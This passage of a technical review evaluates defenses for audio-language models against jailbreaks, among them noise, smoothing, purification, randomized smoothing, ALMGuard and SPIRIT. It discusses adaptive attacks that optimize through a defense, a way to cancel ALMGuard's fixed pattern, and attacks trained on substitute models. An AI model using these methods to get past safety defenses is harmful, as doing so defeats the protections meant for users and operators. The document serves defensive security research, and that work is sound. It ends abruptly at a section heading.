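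Peri and colleagues measured helpfulness at 30 and 60 dB but ran the adaptive attack at 24 dB, so their data don't give even one point on the trade-off curve. It seems reasonable to guess that S-FlanT5 would be no more helpful at 24 dB than at 30 dB, which would pair a helpfulness of 30% or less with a worst-case attack success rate of at least 68%.

### Heavier noise, smoothing and downsampling

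*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) used noise as a baseline for a different defense and measured the noise's effect on utility more carefully. It tested Qwen2-Audio at three noise levels and with a noise-reduction algorithm from research on animal calls. The attack success rates below are for static attacks.

| Defense | Word error rate, clear speech | Word error rate, harder speech | Answer score (1–10) | Attack success rate |
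|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 | 79.5% |
| Light noise | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 | 2.4% |
| Medium noise | 15.56% | 40.64% | 5.47 | 1.4% |
| Heavy noise | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 | 4.1% |
| Denoiser | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 | 0.8% |

Light noise provided nearly all the protection. Going from light to heavy noise almost quadrupled the word error rate on clear speech without adding protection. The attack success rates may make the defenses look more effective than they were, because Djanibekov and colleagues detected harmful answers by matching phrases, which they acknowledge can count a garbled answer as safe.

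Light noise raised word error rate by less than 5 points on the clear recordings and by 16 points on the harder ones, which come from the part of LibriSpeech that speech recognizers find more difficult. An average over easy speech therefore hides that the defense does more harm to people the model already had trouble understanding.

Three mild treatments appear as baselines in Jin and colleagues' tests. One adds faint noise, another replaces each sample with an average over its close neighbors (smoothing), and the last resamples the clip from 16 kHz to 14 kHz and back, which discards everything above 7 kHz. These are the results on Qwen2-Audio, again for static attacks:

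| | None | Noise | Smoothing | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success rate** | | | | |
| Optimized noise after the request | 86.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 10.6% |
| Optimized change throughout the clip | 80.8% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 34.8% |
| One noise prefix for all requests | 54.3% | 18.1% | 46.7% | 8.6% |
| Automatically reworded requests | 45.0% | 40.4% | 40.6% | 43.9% |
| Persuasive framing | 47.6% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 45.5% |
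| **Benign utility** | | | | |
| Word error rate | 6.85% | 12.14% | 8.72% | 7.85% |
| Answer score (1–10) | 6.25 | 5.65 | 5.55 | 5.85 |

(Undefended Qwen2-Audio has a word error rate of 2.64% in one paper and 6.85% in the other, so comparisons are safe only within a paper.)

The last two attacks are semantic, and these defenses have little effect on them. Averaged over the four models that Jin and colleagues tested, persuasive framing succeeded slightly more often with each of the three treatments than without.

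Even against optimized noise, the protection varies a lot between models. Adding noise cut the first attack's success rate to 3.7% on Qwen2-Audio, but only from 78.1% to 54.8% on LLaMA-Omni, which also uses the Whisper encoder. The effect on the answer score varies too. On the newer Qwen2.5-Omni, noise cut this attack's success rate from 26.4% to 1.4% and barely changed the answer score (7.26 before, 7.27 after). An operator therefore can't rely on a paper about another model to estimate either effect.

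Smoothing and downsampling are fixed filters that don't obstruct gradients. When Jin and colleagues let the attacker optimize through each baseline defense on LLaMA-Omni, the attack success rate exceeded 70% against all of them.

### Denoising and purification

In Djanibekov and colleagues' tests, the denoiser gave better transcription, better answers and fewer successful attacks than any of the three levels of added noise. Removing noise looks better than adding it, at least when the attacker doesn't know about the denoiser.

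Diffusion purification does both. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise back into realistic data in small steps. The purifier first adds Gaussian noise to the clip, enough to blur the attacker's adjustments, and then has the diffusion model remove it. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) writes the noising step as

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon,$$

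where $x$ is the waveform, $\epsilon$ the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the step number $t$ grows. Defense strength is the choice of $t$. With a small $t$ the perturbation may survive, and with a large one the diffusion model has to invent much of what it puts back.

*Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) brought the method to audio with AudioPure, which it presents as a plug-in that doesn't require retraining the protected classifier. AudioPure was applied to single-word commands. *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) moved to whole sentences and studied how the number of noising steps affects both clean and attacked speech. It also calls simpler input transformations ineffective against adaptive attacks.

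Purification probably degrades an audio-language model's performance more than a speech recognizer's. According to *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), purification that improves recognition can remove the evidence that a deepfake detector needs. A similar problem arises when a user asks what is rattling in the background of a recording, because a purifier that restores clean speech may well treat the rattle as noise. The ordinary denoiser in *SPIRIT* fits this pattern. It raised the word error rate on clear speech by less than a point, but lowered the answer score by half a point on a benchmark that includes questions about sounds and music.

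Adaptive attackers can also bypass purifiers, including diffusion models, by differentiating through them, as Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) point out in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models*. If the long chain of denoising steps makes that too computationally demanding, an attacker can try the identity function as a substitute.

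### Randomized smoothing and what one noisy pass lacks

Randomized smoothing offers a proof of robustness, though only against a limited set of attacks. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \Pr_{\epsilon}\big[f(x + \epsilon) = k\big], \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $f$ is the ordinary classifier, $k$ runs over its possible answers and $\sigma$ is the noise level. Let $\underline{p_A}$ be a lower confidence bound on the share of noisy copies that get the top answer. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, give the guarantee, which comes from work by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019. If $\underline{p_A}$ exceeds one half, no perturbation shorter than

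$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$$

can change the answer of $g$. Length means the square root of the summed squares of the samples, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.999 into about 3.1. The proof works because the cloud of noisy copies around $x$ overlaps heavily with the cloud around a slightly shifted $x$, so a large majority in one cloud remains a majority in the other.

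A larger $\sigma$ spreads the noise more widely, which increases the radius, but it also makes the input harder to classify, which shrinks the majority. When Park and colleagues raised $\sigma$ eightfold on two small classifiers, the median radius also grew eightfold. Certified accuracy stayed near 92% for spoken keywords and fell from 68.7% to 65.5% for environmental sounds. These classifiers were trained on noisy audio, and an audio-language model may have had less of this training.

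Peri and colleagues describe their own defense as a simplified version of randomized smoothing with a single pass. The simplification removes the guarantee. The theorem covers the majority vote, whereas a single pass returns one random draw from it. One draw also can't show that any answer has a majority. If all $n$ copies agree and the operator accepts a failure chance of $\alpha$, the best possible bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. With $\alpha = 0.001$:

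| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Best possible $\underline{p_A}$ | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | none |
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ |

Park and colleagues used 10,000 copies, and their median clip reached the ceiling in the last row. A voice assistant could hardly run its language model 10,000 times per question.

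Even then the radius is tiny. Noise of level $\sigma$ on a clip of $N$ samples has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{N}$, while the certified perturbation has a length of at most 3.2σ. The certified perturbation is therefore quieter than the noise by

$$20 \log_{10} \frac{\sqrt{N}}{3.2} \text{ dB},$$

which comes to 32 dB for one second of audio at 16 kHz and 39 dB for five seconds. The median certificates in Park and colleagues' tests accordingly cover only perturbations 66 to 91 dB below the signal.

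For *SpeechGuard*, by the same arithmetic, adding noise at 24 dB to 10,000 copies of a five-second question could certify robustness only to perturbations at least 63 dB quieter than the speech. The attacks on the undefended models were about that quiet. The adaptive attack, at 10 dB, was more than 50 dB louder than that limit.

Park and colleagues are mainly concerned that a certificate applies only to the representation that receives the noise. Adding noise to the spectrogram certifies against changes to the spectrogram, but that radius doesn't translate simply into a limit on changes to the waveform, which is what an attacker may send. On environmental sounds, spectrogram smoothing had higher certified accuracy than waveform smoothing (68.4% against 65.5%), but the two figures are for different guarantees.

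A chatbot also has no fixed list of answers to vote on. Shamsaie and Modarressi solve this by using a judge to sort responses into a finite set of classes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that write free text about images, and notes that text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise. The recording of a reworded request falls far outside any of these radii, so a certificate for the waveform does not cover semantic attacks.

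### An adaptive test with utility beside it

Shamsaie and Modarressi report the pair of numbers missing from *SpeechGuard*, but for a somewhat different system, a Moshi-style dialogue model that listens and speaks at the same time. Their attacker had the weights and full knowledge of the defense, but had to keep the perturbation quiet enough for the speech to mask it from a listener. They tested jailbreaks as well as hijacks, which force the model to give a response the attacker chose.

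| Defense | Jailbreak success, adaptive | Hijack success, adaptive | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 91.7% | 7.4% |
| Denoiser (Demucs) | 44.6% | 53.7% | 7.9% |
| Input smoothing | 24.4% | 28.9% | 9.8% |

Both defenses still helped against an attacker who knew about them. Smoothing cut jailbreaks by two thirds, but it added 2.4 points of word error rate and made the model worse at taking turns in conversation. The denoiser reduced utility less but also gave weaker protection. *SPIRIT* had found that denoising stopped almost all attacks with almost no loss of utility, but it used static attacks, a different model and a different denoiser.

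These defenses are baselines in a paper that promotes a rival method. The researchers had good reason to attack them hard, so the results are more believable than a designer's test of their own defense. The rival method trains the model on specially shaped noise and needs no extra processing at run time. Jailbreaks against it succeeded 9.1% of the time, and its word error rate was 7.7%, both lower than for either baseline. However, operators can use it only if they can retrain the model. It also has a robustness certificate, which requires 1,000 noisy copies and covers only perturbations about 26 dB below the attacker's limit.

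The 24.4% figure for smoothing applies only to an attacker who has to stay inaudible. Peri and colleagues lifted that restriction, and their attacker succeeded most of the time by being louder, though they used a different model and noise level. An operator worried about sounds hidden in somebody else's audio can give the 24.4% some weight, but it is a poor guide to attacks by the operator's own users.

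## Adding a learned perturbation to the spectrogram

The ALMGuard defense (Jin et al., NeurIPS 2025) adds the same pattern to every clip's Mel-spectrogram, so it requires only one addition at run time. Jin and colleagues computed the pattern in advance to make the model refuse jailbreaks, whereas noise and filters disturb everything in a recording without favoring refusal in particular.

Feng and colleagues call this approach "defensive activation", as opposed to purification. It rests on the hypothesis that safety-trained models have "shortcuts", or input sensitivities that lead to refusal when triggered. This is made more plausible by an attack in the same paper, in which a single noise prefix, optimized once, pushes a model toward compliance on many different requests. ALMGuard uses the same kind of optimization to push a model toward refusal.

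### Optimizing for refusal

Let $M(x)$ be the spectrogram of a harmful request $x$, let $a(x)$ be the request after an attack has altered it, and let $\delta$ be the pattern. Jin and colleagues fix one short sentence of refusal, $y^{\text{safe}}$, as the desired answer to every jailbreak. Their safety loss is

$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\sum_{j} \log P\big(y^{\text{safe}}_j \,\big|\, M(a(x)) + \delta,\; y^{\text{safe}}_{<j}\big),$$

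which is small when the model gives each token of the refusal a high probability, given the tokens before it. They then look for the pattern with the lowest average loss over many jailbreaks, while no cell of the spectrogram may change by more than $\epsilon$.

The training set comes from applying three attacks to 50 spoken harmful requests. AdvWave appends optimized noise to the request. AdvWave-P spreads the optimized change over the whole clip. PAIR-Audio uses a second language model to reword the request until the attack succeeds, then converts the text to speech.

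None of these clips is harmless. The original formulation limits how far the pattern may change the model's response to harmless inputs, but Jin and colleagues don't enforce this limit directly. They first tried adding a transcription loss to penalize patterns that made speech harder to transcribe. With the pattern free to change all 128 frequency bands, the extra loss lowered Qwen2-Audio's word error rate only from 26.85% to 24.73%, compared with 6.85% for the undefended model.

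### Choosing the frequency bands

Restricting the pattern to a few well-chosen bands worked much better. For each band $f$, Jin and colleagues measure how strongly the two losses respond to small changes there, averaged over the $T$ time frames of the spectrogram $p$:

$$g^{\text{safe}}_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{safe}}}{\partial p_{f,t}}\right|, \qquad g^{\text{speech}}_f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{speech}}}{\partial p_{f,t}}\right|.$$

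Here $L_{\text{speech}}$ is the loss when Whisper transcribes the clip. The sensitivity ratio is

$$s_f = \frac{g^{\text{safe}}_f}{g^{\text{speech}}_f + c},$$

where $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The $k$ bands with the highest ratios form the mask $m$, which is 1 in those bands and 0 elsewhere.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a band in the middle of the speech range has a safety gradient of 2 and a speech gradient of 10, while a higher band has a value of 1 for both. The middle band has twice the influence on refusal, but the higher band enters the mask first because its ratio of safety gradient to speech gradient is 1, compared with 0.2 for the middle band.

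Training then repeats the update

$$\delta \leftarrow m \odot \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta - \eta\, \nabla_\delta L_{\text{safe}}\big),$$

computing the loss with $m \odot \delta$ added to the spectrogram. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips every cell of the pattern to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. One mask serves all clips, because the most useful bands turned out to be similar from clip to clip. They were also similar across the four models in the study.

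The ratio measures harm to harmless users only through transcription. A band could score high because it matters little for recognizing words, even if it carries a singer's voice or a barking dog that a user wants to ask about. The procedure also does not penalize the model for refusing harmless questions that it can transcribe correctly.

### What more bands cost

The number of bands $k$ sets the defense strength, and Jin and colleagues used 48 for most of their tests. The table shows their results on Qwen2-Audio, all against static attacks. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

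| Bands altered | PAIR-Audio success | AdvWave-P success | AdvWave success | Word error rate | Answer score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defense) | 45.0% | 80.8% | 86.4% | 6.85% | 6.25 |
| 16 | – | 12.5% | – | 7.61% | – |
| 48 | 34.9% | 11.7% | 3.1% | 8.70% | 5.69 |
| 128 | 27.5% | 12.7% | 3.1% | 26.85% | 5.08 |

The first 48 bands lower PAIR-Audio's success by 10.1 points and add 1.85 points of word error rate. The other 80 bands lower success by a further 7.4 points and add 18.15 points of word error rate. They therefore add about 13 times as much word error rate for each point of reduction in attack success. This is roughly what one would expect if the mask first takes the bands that add the least word error rate per point of reduction.

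Altering 16 bands lowers the success rate of AdvWave-P, which uses optimized noise, to 12.5%, and the small differences with more bands look like chance. An operator worried only about static acoustic attacks could stop at 16. Altering more bands helps against reworded requests, but PAIR-Audio keeps more than half of its original success rate even when every band is altered.

On Qwen2.5-Omni, small values of $k$ failed to stop semantic attacks, so Jin and colleagues altered all 128 bands. This lowered the answer score from 7.26 to 6.02 but reduced PAIR-Audio's success rate only from 60.4% to 51.2%. Plain smoothing reduced it further, to 46.2%, and left the answer score at 7.23. ALMGuard had the lowest average attack success rate over all six attacks, at 20.7%, but a prompt with example refusals came within a percentage point of that and had a much better answer score.

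On a third model, Lyra-Base, the pattern seemed to cost nothing. Word error rate even improved, from 9.03% to 7.87%. But AdvWave's success fell only from 23.1% to 10.6%, whereas added noise brought it down to 0.2%. In their discussion, Jin and colleagues put such differences down to the traits of each model and advise operators to adjust $k$ for their own deployment. (All the results come from single runs, so differences of a point or two mean nothing.)

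### When the attacker has the pattern

Jin and colleagues ran their adaptive test on LLaMA-Omni against ALMGuard as well as the baselines. The attacker optimized AdvWave's appended noise with the trained pattern added at every step. The answer scores below come from a separate test on the same model.

| Defense on LLaMA-Omni | Static AdvWave | Adaptive AdvWave | Answer score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
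| None | 78.1% | 78.1% | 4.95 |
| Added noise | 54.8% | 78.3% | 4.67 |
| Smoothing | 56.5% | 80.6% | 4.87 |
| Downsampling | 54.2% | 79.0% | 4.93 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 46.2% | 72.9% | 4.50 |
| Example refusals in the prompt | 21.7% | 73.3% | 3.41 |
| ALMGuard | 2.9% | 66.2% | 4.68 |

ALMGuard lowered the attack's success rate from 78.1% to 66.2%, according to the labels on the paper's bar chart. That is a fall of 11.9 percentage points, or 15% in relative terms. The paper's text describes it as a reduction of 11.9% compared with the original attack, which could be misread as a relative fall to 68.8%. The paper also writes percentage points as percentages elsewhere, for instance when it calls the rise in word error rate from 6.85% to 8.70% an increase of 1.85%.

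The pattern reduced attack success by 75.2 percentage points in the static test but by only 11.9 in the adaptive one. Once the attacker had the pattern, about 84% of the apparent protection disappeared and roughly two in three attacks succeeded.

The remaining 11.9-point difference is probably not sampling error, since its standard error is under 3 points if the test used all 520 recordings in the dataset. It is less clear what the difference measures. The pattern makes refusal more likely, so the attacker may simply need more optimization steps to overcome it. Jin and colleagues don't report whether success was still rising when the attack stopped. They also tried only one adaptive attack, on the model where ALMGuard had its best static results. On that model, the six static attacks had an average success rate of 8.1%, compared with 13.5% to 20.7% on the other three.

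There is a more basic reason to doubt that 66.2% is near the worst case. ALMGuard adds a known constant to the spectrogram. If an attacker could produce a recording $x'$ for which

$$M(x') \approx M(x) - m \odot \delta,$$

then the defended model would receive approximately $M(x)$, the same input that the undefended model gets from $x$, and would presumably answer in the same way. How closely a real recording can do this is an open question, since neighboring cells of a spectrogram overlap and can't all change independently. An evaluation with full access ought to measure it.

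Even so, the comparison helps show which defenses are worth using against this attacker. Added noise, smoothing and downsampling all have lower answer scores and slightly higher attack success than no defense, so an operator would do better without them. ALMGuard has lower attack success and a better answer score than either prompt defense. The remaining choice is between no defense and ALMGuard, which lowers attack success by 11.9 points and the answer score by 0.27 points. I don't think this is a bad tradeoff, but the benefit is far smaller than the static column suggests.

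Even if an operator kept the pattern secret, an attacker with a model's weights could train a substitute and optimize against that, because the code for making a pattern is public and the best bands overlap heavily across models. The attack's success rate would presumably fall between 2.9% and 66.2%, but nobody has reported the actual figure.

Research on hardware security has found the same weakness. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tested a fixed perturbation that follows a public rule and is meant to confuse an attacker's classifier. With the defense at its strongest, one classifier was 45.5% accurate, but retraining it on perturbed data brought its accuracy back up to 56.5%. The paper concludes that such a perturbation is obfuscation and suggests drawing a new secret one for each use. For ALMGuard, that would mean training many patterns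 and picking one at random for each clip. An attacker could respond by averaging gradients over patterns of their own, which would work well if the patterns resemble each other.

### Did smoothing help the attacker?

Strangely for a defense, smoothing raised the attack's success rate from 78.1% to 80.6%. Jin and colleagues hypothesize that the transformation acts like data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data so that the result works under more conditions. An attacker who optimizes against the undefended model can end up with noise that depends on the exact values of neighboring samples. When the attacker optimizes with smoothing applied, the model receives only local averages, so the optimization has to find coarser noise that still works after averaging. Such noise may be more reliable in general.

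The other results fit this explanation only loosely. Augmentation normally varies the input, but smoothing and downsampling apply the same transformation at every step. Added noise is the only one of the three that can vary, and it raised success by just 0.2 points, or one recording in 520. The two filters may instead help by keeping the optimization away from fragile high-frequency solutions.

A transformation might also weaken refusals directly, as can happen with text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) found that SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt, raised attack success on Phi-4-14b from 24 to 38 out of 100. On LLaMA-Omni, however, smoothing slightly lowered the success of both PAIR-Audio and persuasive framing, so weaker refusals are probably not the explanation here.

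The rise of 2.5 points could also be due to chance, since it is about 13 recordings and about one standard error. Playing the noise optimized through smoothing to the undefended model would help test this. If the augmentation hypothesis is right, the noise should succeed there more than 78.1% of the time.

### The generalization theorem

Jin and colleagues support their experiments with two theoretical results. One concerns jailbreaks that the training set didn't contain. Let $\hat{R}(\delta)$ be the average safety loss on the $n$ training clips, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $R(\delta)$ be the expected loss on jailbreaks in real use. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

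$$R(\delta) \le \hat{R}(\delta) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far the average of a sample can differ from the true average. Fifty requests under three attacks give at most 150 clips. With 150 clips and $\alpha = 0.05$, the last term is 0.11.

The inequality assumes that the clips are independent draws from the jailbreaks the system will meet in use. These clips come from a benchmark, and three versions of the same request are hardly independent. The inequality also assumes that the pattern was fixed before the sample was seen, but $\delta$ was optimized to do well on these clips. The optimization could adjust 144,000 numbers (48 bands over the 3,000 frames of a 30-second spectrogram) to fit only 150 clips. A valid theorem would have to bound the gap for every pattern the optimization could have produced, which would make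 the last term much larger.

The theorem's remaining assumption is that the distribution of jailbreaks is fixed. An adaptive attacker violates it by building jailbreaks after seeing the pattern, which makes the distribution depend on $\delta$. A low loss on old attacks therefore does not imply a low loss on new ones. On LLaMA-Omni, the result was 2.9% for old attacks and 66.2% for new ones.

The proof also has a smaller error in how it rescales the loss. It uses $\log V$ as an upper bound on the loss for a single token, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. This bound is wrong because $\log V is the loss of a model that gives every token equal probability. A jailbroken model that assigns high probability to starting with "Sure" can give the first word of a refusal a probability far below $1/V$, which makes the loss greater than $\log V$. Capping the loss would fix this.

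Even if every assumption held, the guarantee would provide little information about attack success. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a ten-token refusal and a training loss of zero, a rescaled loss of 0.11 still allows a jailbreak for which the model gives the refusal sentence a probability of about three in a million.

A sound version would take almost no extra work. Attack success is already between 0 and 1, and 470 of the 520 requests were not used in training. If the evaluator treats those 470 as independent draws and applies the inequality to the attack success rate on them, the margin is about 6 points. This would be a valid guarantee, but only for a static attack on requests of this type.

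The tests on unseen attacks are better evidence than the theorem. Averaged over the four models, the success rate of the universal noise prefix fell from 29.3% to 1.9%. The rate fell from 18.3% to 10.9% for placing examples of compliance before the request, and only from 41.2% to 36.0% for persuasive framing. The pattern transferred well to the noise prefix, which is optimized noise and resembles two of the three training attacks, but poorly to persuasive framing.

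### The bound on harm to benign use

The other result limits how much the pattern can change the model's loss on harmless tasks. Jin and colleagues assume that the encoder's output moves by at most $L_{\text{enc}}$ times the total change to the spectrogram, and that the task loss then changes by at most $G_{\max}$ times that movement. The mask allows changes in $kT$ cells, each of at most $\epsilon$, so

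$$|\Delta L_{\text{task}}| \le G_{\max}\, L_{\text{enc}}\, k\, T\, \epsilon.$$

The bound grows in proportion to the number of bands and to the permitted change in each cell, consistent with the fact that a stronger defense can do more damage. But Jin and colleagues don't estimate either of its constants, so nobody can calculate the bound for an actual model or use it to choose $k$.

Its linear growth in $k$ also doesn't match the measured increase in word error rate. Going from 48 bands to 128 multiplies $k$ by 2.7, but it multiplied the increase for Qwen2-Audio by nearly 11, from 1.85 points to 20. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because word error rate is a different quantity from the loss, and $L_{\text{enc}}$ should be larger when the mask includes bands that matter for speech. But most of what an operator would want to know depends on constants that the theorem leaves unknown.

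Jin and colleagues argue that $L_{\text{enc}}$ is moderate because the mask favors bands where transcription is insensitive to change. This argument applies only to very small changes and their effect on transcription. The encoder's output could still change in ways that don't affect the transcription but matter for answering a question about music.

I think the larger difficulty is that the same reasoning applies to harmful requests. With the safety loss in place of the task loss, the inequality limits how much the pattern can improve safety. If the right-hand side were tiny for all clips, the defense wouldn't work. ALMGuard therefore works only if the model is much more sensitive to the pattern on jailbreaks than on harmless requests, and neither assumption gives a reason to expect that.

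### A test by other researchers

Liao and colleagues compared their own defense with others, including ALMGuard, on Qwen2-Audio. They retrained ALMGuard's perturbation on their own data and tested it on three sets of fixed attacks that together cover altered audio, disguised wording, several languages and multi-speaker dialogues.

| | No defense | ALMGuard, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AJailBench | 12.55% | 13.09% |
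| Attack success, JALMBench | 16.70% | 22.73% |
| Attack success, SACRED-Bench | 42.45% | 43.55% |
| Benign refusal rate, spoken XSTest | 36.8% | 48.8% |

ALMGuard gave no protection on any of the three benchmarks. The differences on AJailBench and SACRED-Bench are small enough to be due to chance, but the 6-point rise on JALMBench probably isn't, if the test used all 946 recordings in the two subsets.

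These results come from the designers of a rival defense, who had less reason to tune ALMGuard carefully than its inventors did. The benchmarks also exclude AdvWave, so they don't bear on ALMGuard's best static results. The two papers partly agree, since Jin and colleagues found that ALMGuard reduced the success rate of persuasive framing on Qwen2-Audio only from 47.6% to 46.2%. They concede that the perturbation doesn't address the intent behind a request, and suggest adding an objective that addresses intent or combining ALMGuard with another defense.

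The increase in benign refusals is the more useful finding, because Jin and colleagues reported word error rate and answer scores but no benign refusal rate. One would expect an increase, since the pattern is trained only to produce refusals and the mask protects only transcription. The pattern may make the model more cautious about requests that openly sound harmful, as XSTest prompts do, but not about disguised jailbreaks. That would explain why Liao and colleagues saw more refusals of harmless questions without any fall in attack success.

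## Changing the model's internal activations

Noise, filters and ALMGuard's pattern alter the sound before the model processes it. An operator who has the model's weights can also change its activations while it runs. Researchers have tried this on audio-language models in two ways, by repairing the neurons that an attack disturbs most and by shifting activations toward refusal.

### SPIRIT's three steps

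Djanibekov and colleagues based *SPIRIT* on the hypothesis that optimized noise works through the minority of neurons unusually sensitive to it. If so, changing only those neurons should stop the attack without disrupting the rest of the model's processing.

The first step ranks the neurons. Let $a_n(x)$ be a neuron's activation at position $n$ of a recording $x$, and let $\delta$ be the attacker's noise. The neuron's sensitivity $S$ is its average change over all $N$ positions:

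$$S = \frac{|a_1(x+\delta) - a_1(x)| + \dots + |a_N(x+\delta) - a_N(x)|}{N}.$$

The second step selects the top $k$ percent, where $k$ is the defense strength and lies between 0.1 and 20. Selecting by rank stopped attacks at a lower $k$ than selecting at random, which gives the hypothesis some support.

The third step changes the selected neurons, either in the audio encoder or in the language model, in one of three ways:

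- Patching replaces the neuron's activation with the one that a clean recording would produce.
- Bias addition adds 1 to the activation.
- Pruning sets the activation to zero.

A deployed system has no clean version of an attacker's recording, so patching has to use a denoised copy. The method triples the computation needed for inference, presumably because the model processes the original, then the denoised copy, and then the original again with patched activations.

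### What harmless users lose

These are the results on Qwen2-Audio. A dash means that the paper gives no figure.

| Intervention | Attack success rate | Answer score (1–10) | Word error rate, clear speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% | 5.25% |
| Denoiser alone | 0.8% | 6.28 | 3.40% | 6.80% |
| Encoder, patch 10% | 0.1% | 6.41 | 2.86% | 6.27% |
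| Encoder, bias on 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.97 | 85.93% | 90.68% |
| Encoder, prune 5% | 0.4% | 6.49 | – | – |
| Language model, patch 5% | 3.7% | 6.80 | 3.15% | 5.89% |
| Language model, patch 20% | 1.0% | 6.83 | 3.66% | 6.69% |
| Language model, bias on 5% | 31.6% | 6.75 | – | – |
| Language model, bias on 20% | 2.6% | 5.83 | – | – |
| Language model, prune 5% | 39.8% | 6.63 | – | – |
| Language model, prune 20% | 9.6% | 5.64 | – | – |

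Patching 5% of the language model's neurons barely changed its measured performance. On a tenth of AIR-Bench-Chat, about 200 questions, the answer score rose from 6.77 to 6.80. The sample is too small for that rise to be meaningful, but a large loss would probably have been visible. On MELD, a test of recognizing seven emotions in dialogue, accuracy fell from 27.4% to 27.2%. Patching 20% of the encoder's neurons reduced emotion accuracy more, to 24.0%, which is lower than the denoiser's 25.7%.

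Adding a bias to one encoder neuron in a thousand made the model get most words wrong when asked to transcribe. The resulting attack success rate of 0.3% is not evidence of safety, because the phrase-matching judge counts broken output as safe. The answer score was 5.97, almost the same as under light noise, even though the word error rate under light noise was only 7.25%. Either the answer score doesn't detect severe damage, or the bias mainly stopped the model from following the instruction to transcribe.

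For LLaMA-Omni, the paper prints only sample answers. One of the four examples it labels "successfully defended" is also broken output that keeps repeating the same few words about paying taxes.

Encoder pruning looks better than the denoiser on both attack success and answer score. But in their preprint, Djanibekov and colleagues label the same three pruning results 1%, 2% and 3% instead of 5%, 10% and 20%, so it's unclear how much they pruned.

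In the language model, bias addition and pruning show the usual trade-off between protection and answer quality. Modifying 20% of neurons instead of 5% sharply reduced attack success but lowered the answer score by about a point. Patching shows no such trade-off, but the researchers also tested its protection using information that no deployed defense would have.

### Why the two measurements describe different systems

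Write $F(x, d)$ for the model's answer to recording $x$ when the patched activations come from recording $d$, and let $D$ be the denoiser. For a harmful request $x$ with attack noise $\delta$ and a harmless request $u$, the paper measured protection and utility on

$$F(x+\delta,\; x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(u,\; D(u)).$$

An operator under attack would be running

$$F(x+\delta,\; D(x+\delta)),$$

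which the paper didn't test. Djanibekov and colleagues used clean recordings in the protection test to keep the denoiser's artifacts out of the result. That's a reasonable way to study the mechanism, but it makes the defense's job much easier. Qwen2-Audio gave no harmful answers to the plain spoken requests, so patching copied activations from a run in which the model had already behaved safely.

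Each patching result pairs protection measured using the actual clean audio with utility measured using the denoiser's estimate of it, so only the utility figures include the loss caused by the denoiser. The paper plots these pairs and draws a frontier through the best ones, but no single system has been shown to achieve both the protection and the utility of any patching point on it.

The mismatch may not matter much against static attacks, because the denoiser alone stopped nearly all of them. It matters more if the attacker optimizes noise to survive denoising, because $D(x+\delta)$ then still contains the attack, and patching copies its effects into the neurons most sensitive to it. Patching also does little against a persuasively worded request, which has no noise to remove and so no cleaner version to copy from.

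(Bias addition and pruning copy nothing from a clean recording, so their two measurements are closer to describing one system. The ranking of neurons may still have differed between the tests.)

### Is an attacker with gradients already the strongest case?

*SPIRIT* tested its defenses against static attacks. Neither the main text nor the appendices report an attack optimized while patching, bias addition or pruning was active. Djanibekov and colleagues nevertheless conclude that they defended against a highly capable attacker, who can compute gradients through the target model, and that they therefore did not need to test weaker attackers in a transfer setting.

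The paper is right that a defense that withstands every attack available to a strong attacker also withstands the subset available to a weaker one. But its attacker computed gradients through the undefended model, and the evaluation then played the resulting recordings to the defended model. These are transferred attacks, which the paper dismisses as too weak to be worth testing.

This attacker is also not stronger than every attacker with less access, because even someone who can only query the defended system learns how the defense behaves.

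The paper's static test is weak evidence that patching would withstand an adaptive attack. Light noise, used as a baseline, cut attack success to 2.4%, lower than the 3.7% for patching 5% of the language model. On another model, Peri and colleagues also found that static attacks succeeded about 2% of the time against noise, but their adaptive attack raised that rate to 68%.

An adaptive test wouldn't need new techniques. Pruning a fixed list of neurons or adding a bias to them produces a slightly different network, and the same gradient attack applies to it. For patching, the evaluator would have to include the denoiser and the extra passes in the optimization. That would be slow, since the original attack took about a day of computing for each of eight categories of request on Qwen2-Audio, but it's feasible for a research group.

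### Steering toward refusal

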